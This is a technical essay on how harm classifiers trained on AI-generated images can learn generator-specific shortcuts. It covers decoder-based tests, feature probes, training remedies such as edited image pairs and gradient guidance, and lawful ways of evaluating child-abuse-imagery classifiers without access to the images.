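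Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful images from its training generator and 60% of harmful photographs. If it catches 62% of harmful images from the held-out generator, that suggests it relies on traces specific to its training generator. If it catches 93%, it may rely on traces that the two generators share, or the photographs may be harder to classify. The false alarm rates on harmless images help distinguish these explanations.

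The choice of generator matters because a trace can be specific to one version of a generator. An image produced by a decoder barely changes when it goes through the same encoder and decoder again, while a photograph changes more. Pandey measured this change to identify generated images. With the exact decoders of four versions of Stable Diffusion, the method caught 94% to 100% of their images at a false alarm rate of 5%. With nearly identical versions of those decoders, it caught only 7% to 42%. Detectors that learn from examples are often less specific, but a later version of the training generator may still leave a somewhat different trace.

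Testing on a generator is stricter when it is unrelated to the ones used in training. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* compares detectors trained on photographs and generated copies of them. The detector trained on copies from a diffusion model's decoder did better on diffusion images, and the one trained on copies from a GAN did better on GAN images. A developer whose training images all come from diffusion models should therefore also test on images from a different kind of generator, if one is available.

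### Passing photographs through a decoder

The developer can also add a generator's trace to a photograph and measure how much the harm score changes. This changes the source while leaving the scene almost untouched. If L(x) is the log-odds of harm that the classifier gives to photograph x, the change is

Δ = L(decoder(encoder(x))) − L(x).

This test doesn't require any harmful images. If artifacts raise the score of every image, they will raise the scores of harmless photographs too.

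Copying also blurs a picture slightly, so a change in score could be due to blur. Pandey trained a detector on photographs, their copies, and a blurred version of each photograph that differed from the original as much as the copy did. All three versions had the same JPEG compression. Without the blurred photographs in training, the detector's false alarm rate on degraded photographs rose to between 13% and 40%.

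The same control works for a harm classifier. Suppose the classifier gives 500 harmless photographs an average log-odds of harm of −3.0, their blurred versions −2.8, and their copies −1.0. The decoder's trace then accounts for the 1.8 difference between the blurred versions and the copies, which multiplies the classifier's odds of harm by about six.

A developer can also pass generated images through the same decoder a second time. These images already carry the trace, so their scores should hardly change. If their scores rise as much as those of the photographs, the trace is probably not the cause.

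A small change in score doesn't prove that the classifier is free of the shortcut, because the test misses artifacts in composition, lighting and drawing style. The classifier may also respond to the trace only when it appears with particular content, such as a gun, so the harmless photographs should include toy guns, surgery, wrestling and other scenes that resemble harm. The test also requires the training generator's exact encoder and decoder, which many companies don't release.

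Processing can also hide the effect. Resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, reduced the detection rates of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 points. The developer should process the copies exactly as the platform processes uploads, then repeat the test without that processing to see whether the effect appears in cleaner files.

A developer can test a text classifier by adding or removing a suspected artifact while keeping the rest of the text the same, as Feng and colleagues did with refusal phrases. This is the closest test available, since text classifiers have no equivalent of a decoder.

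### Predicting the source from the classifier's features

In a third test, the developer records the harm classifier's internal features for natural and generated items, then, without changing the harm classifier, trains a second classifier to predict each item's source from those features.

The developer has to train the second classifier, which predicts whether an item was generated, separately on harmful and harmless items. If 95% of the harmful items and 5% of an equal number of harmless ones are generated, harm alone predicts the source with 95% accuracy. A classifier trained on both groups together could then appear to detect the generator when it was only detecting harm.

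The result also depends on which features the developer examines and how they train the second classifier. In Pandey's experiments with a pretrained image encoder, classifiers trained on ordinary photographs and generated images flagged 15% to 25% of photographs that had passed through a decoder. Classifiers trained on decoded photographs flagged 50% of such photographs using the encoder's final layer and 98% using its middle layers. If the second classifier fails on the final layer, the source may still be detectable in other layers.

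If it succeeds, the harm classifier still may not use the information. Suppose the classifier's last step receives two features, one measuring visible blood (b) and one measuring a decoder's trace (t), and calculates

log-odds of harm = 3b + 0t − 2.

Because the harm classifier's weight on t is 0, adding the trace to a photograph would not change its harm score. If the weight were 2.6, the trace would add 2.6 to the log-odds. A second classifier could predict the source perfectly from t in either case.

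Pretrained encoders carry information about compression and cameras before any training on harm, so a fairer comparison is how well the features predict the source before and after harm training. If the source becomes easier to predict, training has strengthened that information, which is a reason to suspect a shortcut. But only a test that changes the source, such as the decoder test, can show that the harm score depends on it.

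### What each prevention requires

| Prevention | Main requirement | Needs natural harmful examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator and file handling for both classes | A generator that will produce both classes, and control of every processing step | No |
| Near-identical harmful and harmless pairs | Precise editing and checking | For images, usually |
| Several generators | Both classes from each generator, in similar proportions | No |
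| A small natural set | Lawful access and human labels | Yes |
| Provenance-based gradient guidance | A record of which parts of each image the generator changed | In the tested form, yes |

The simplest measure is to use the same generator for both classes, but this can fix only half of the problem. Suppose a developer has 10,000 generated harmful images and 10,000 harmless photographs, and adds 10,000 harmless images from the same generator. Half of the generated images are now harmless, so a generator's trace is only weak evidence of harm. But every photograph in the training set is still harmless, so the classifier can still learn that photographs are never harmful. The new images therefore reduce false alarms on generated images but do little to help the classifier catch harmful photographs.

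A developer who has no natural harmful examples could remove the correlation between source and label by leaving out the harmless photographs, but the classifier would then never see an ordinary photograph in training.

Near-identical pairs make the classifier rely on the detail that decides the label. For *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) took unsafe images from an existing dataset and used an editing model to remove only what made each one unsafe, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture. A second model then checked the edits by answering yes-or-no questions about what should and shouldn't have changed. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, which left about one edit in five, for a total of 1,510 pairs.

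The pairs were hard to classify. None of the general-purpose models tested exceeded 76% accuracy, and GPT-4o scored 63.1%, compared with 68.1% on the original dataset. The most common error was calling both images in a pair safe. When the researchers trained small classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class, adding the edited safe versions improved results on other images from the original dataset.

But in every pair, only the safe image has been through the editing model. A classifier trained on these pairs could learn to treat edited images as safe, and would tend to miss harmful generated images. Testing on the original dataset wouldn't reveal this. A developer could reduce the risk by also making an irrelevant edit to each unsafe image, such as changing the colour of a wall.

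Adding generators widens the range of styles and traces, provided that each one supplies both classes in similar proportions.

A small set of natural harmful images supplies the missing group. Suppose a developer has 200 natural harmful images, 9,800 generated harmful ones, and 5,000 harmless images from each source. Counting each natural harmful image 25 times and each generated harmful image about half a time would give the four groups equal weight. The classifier might then memorise the 200 images, so two-stage training may be a better use of them. But the developer can't use the same images for training and testing, and the crossed test needs about 200. I would reserve them for testing first, because without a test the developer can't know whether the training worked.

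### Provenance-based gradient guidance

*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) changes the training objective instead of the mix of examples, penalising the classifier for relying on pixels that a generator has altered. It applies when a developer knows which pixels those are and which ones show the object that determines the label.

It measures reliance with the input gradient, which is how much the score for the correct label would change if a pixel changed slightly. With a mask M that is 1 for the object and 0 for the altered area, the training loss is

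L = L_cls + α × Σ [(1 − M) × gradient]²,

where L_cls is the ordinary classification loss, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum covers all the pixels. Suppose the gradient is 2 at a pixel on the object, and 1 and −3 at two altered pixels. The penalty is 1² + (−3)² = 10, and the pixel on the object adds nothing. With α = 0.1, the loss rises by 1.

The researchers found the altered area by comparing each edited image with the original photograph and marking the pixels that changed by more than an automatically chosen threshold. They trained a 50-layer network on three datasets in which a generator had changed the surroundings of a bird or other animal.

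| Dataset | Accuracy with photographs only | With generated edits | With edits and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species) | 70.8% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| iWildCam (wild animals at different sites) | 75.0% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 62.2% | 71.4% | 80.7% |

The gain was large only for Waterbirds, where the background is a strong shortcut.

The researchers also tried the method on images made by pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another. Here the penalty discouraged each label's score from depending on pixels from the other photograph. The task was to locate birds after training on species labels alone. Average accuracy rose from 62.3% to 65.1% with an older network and from 91.5% to 92.1% with a newer one. But under the strictest definition of a correct location, the older network's accuracy fell from 28.6% to 23.1%. Average precision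 rose from 38.0% to 39.7% in a test of locating people's actions in video from the positions of their joints.

The improvement depended on penalising the right pixels. The older network's average accuracy was 60.5% with a random mask and 61.1% with a penalty on the whole image, both lower than with no penalty. Small errors in the mask had little effect, however. Enlarging or shrinking the object's area by 30% lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on CUB and Waterbirds. This tolerance is useful because many of the masks for generated edits mistakenly included some background or artifacts.

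Training the older network took 14 GB of memory instead of 10 GB, but it needed 15 passes through the data instead of 50, which cut the training time from 1.9 to 0.6 hours.

The researchers didn't test a harm classifier, and the usual harm dataset doesn't suit the method. In their edited images, the animal was real and the generator changed what was around it. When a generator draws a whole violent scene, it leaves no unaltered area for the classifier to use. If it paints a wound onto a real photograph, the wound and its artifacts are in the same pixels, so a penalty on those pixels would discourage the classifier from using the wound.

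The method could help a developer who has some real harmful images and wants to vary their backgrounds. The developer would still have to paste the original pixels back over the harmful area to remove the decoder's trace, as Nebioglu and colleagues did with backgrounds.

### When the developer may not hold real examples

For child sexual abuse imagery, a developer can lawfully run only part of the crossed test. The harmless groups show false alarms, and the decoder test can show whether a generator's trace raises the score of a harmless photograph. Neither can measure how many real abuse images the classifier would miss.

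Researchers sometimes use a lawful substitute for illegal images. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), which studies how to stop image generators from producing this material, uses pictures of children wearing glasses as a stand-in.

A developer could also build a classifier for a lawful concept with the same generator and processing steps, then run the full crossed test on it. This would show whether the process tends to produce the shortcut, but not how well the real classifier works.

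Another option is to avoid training on abuse images, real or synthetic. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes systems that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. Developers can train both parts on lawful photographs. But when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit, these systems can miss abuse that classifiers trained on confirmed abuse material can detect.

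*Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro et al., 2025) proposes a protocol that uses such related tasks to minimize contact between models and real abuse images. Ernesto et al. (2026) apply it to a dataset held by Brazil's Federal Police. Most of their system never trains on sensitive data. Only a small final model learns from lists of numbers extracted from the real images, and access to that model is restricted.

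Authorised bodies can make the missing measurements but may not be able to publish them. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) describes a classifier built on data from a Polish public agency whose experts work with illegal material. Because of the nature of the data, the researchers could report only false positives on neutral images and adult pornography. These results cover only the harmless half of the crossed test, so readers can't judge recall from them.

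An organization that holds the images could run a developer's classifier on its own computers and return only the number of items flagged in each group. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) offers a precedent, an analysis template that lets researchers learn about abuse datasets without seeing them. The same approach could show whether file format or image size differs between the groups.

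Enough images exist for such a test. According to the UK government, the police's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of unique files, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that assesses reported abuse material, examined more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. The AI-generated and other images would need to be matched by severity, because the foundation placed AI-generated material in the most severe category more often than other material.

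The UK's new defence for authorised testers extends to extreme pornography and to intimate images made or shared without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*). But it may not cover testing a harm classifier for the shortcut, because the government's legislation defines testing narrowly. A filter inside an image generator might fit the definition because it affects what the generator can produce, but a classifier that screens uploads fits less well.

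The need for such tests is likely to grow. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that large platforms will have to detect previously unseen abuse material in publicly shared content from February 2027, if Parliament approves the rules. No published test appears to compare how often the classifiers available for this task miss real abuse photographs with how often they miss AI-generated ones.
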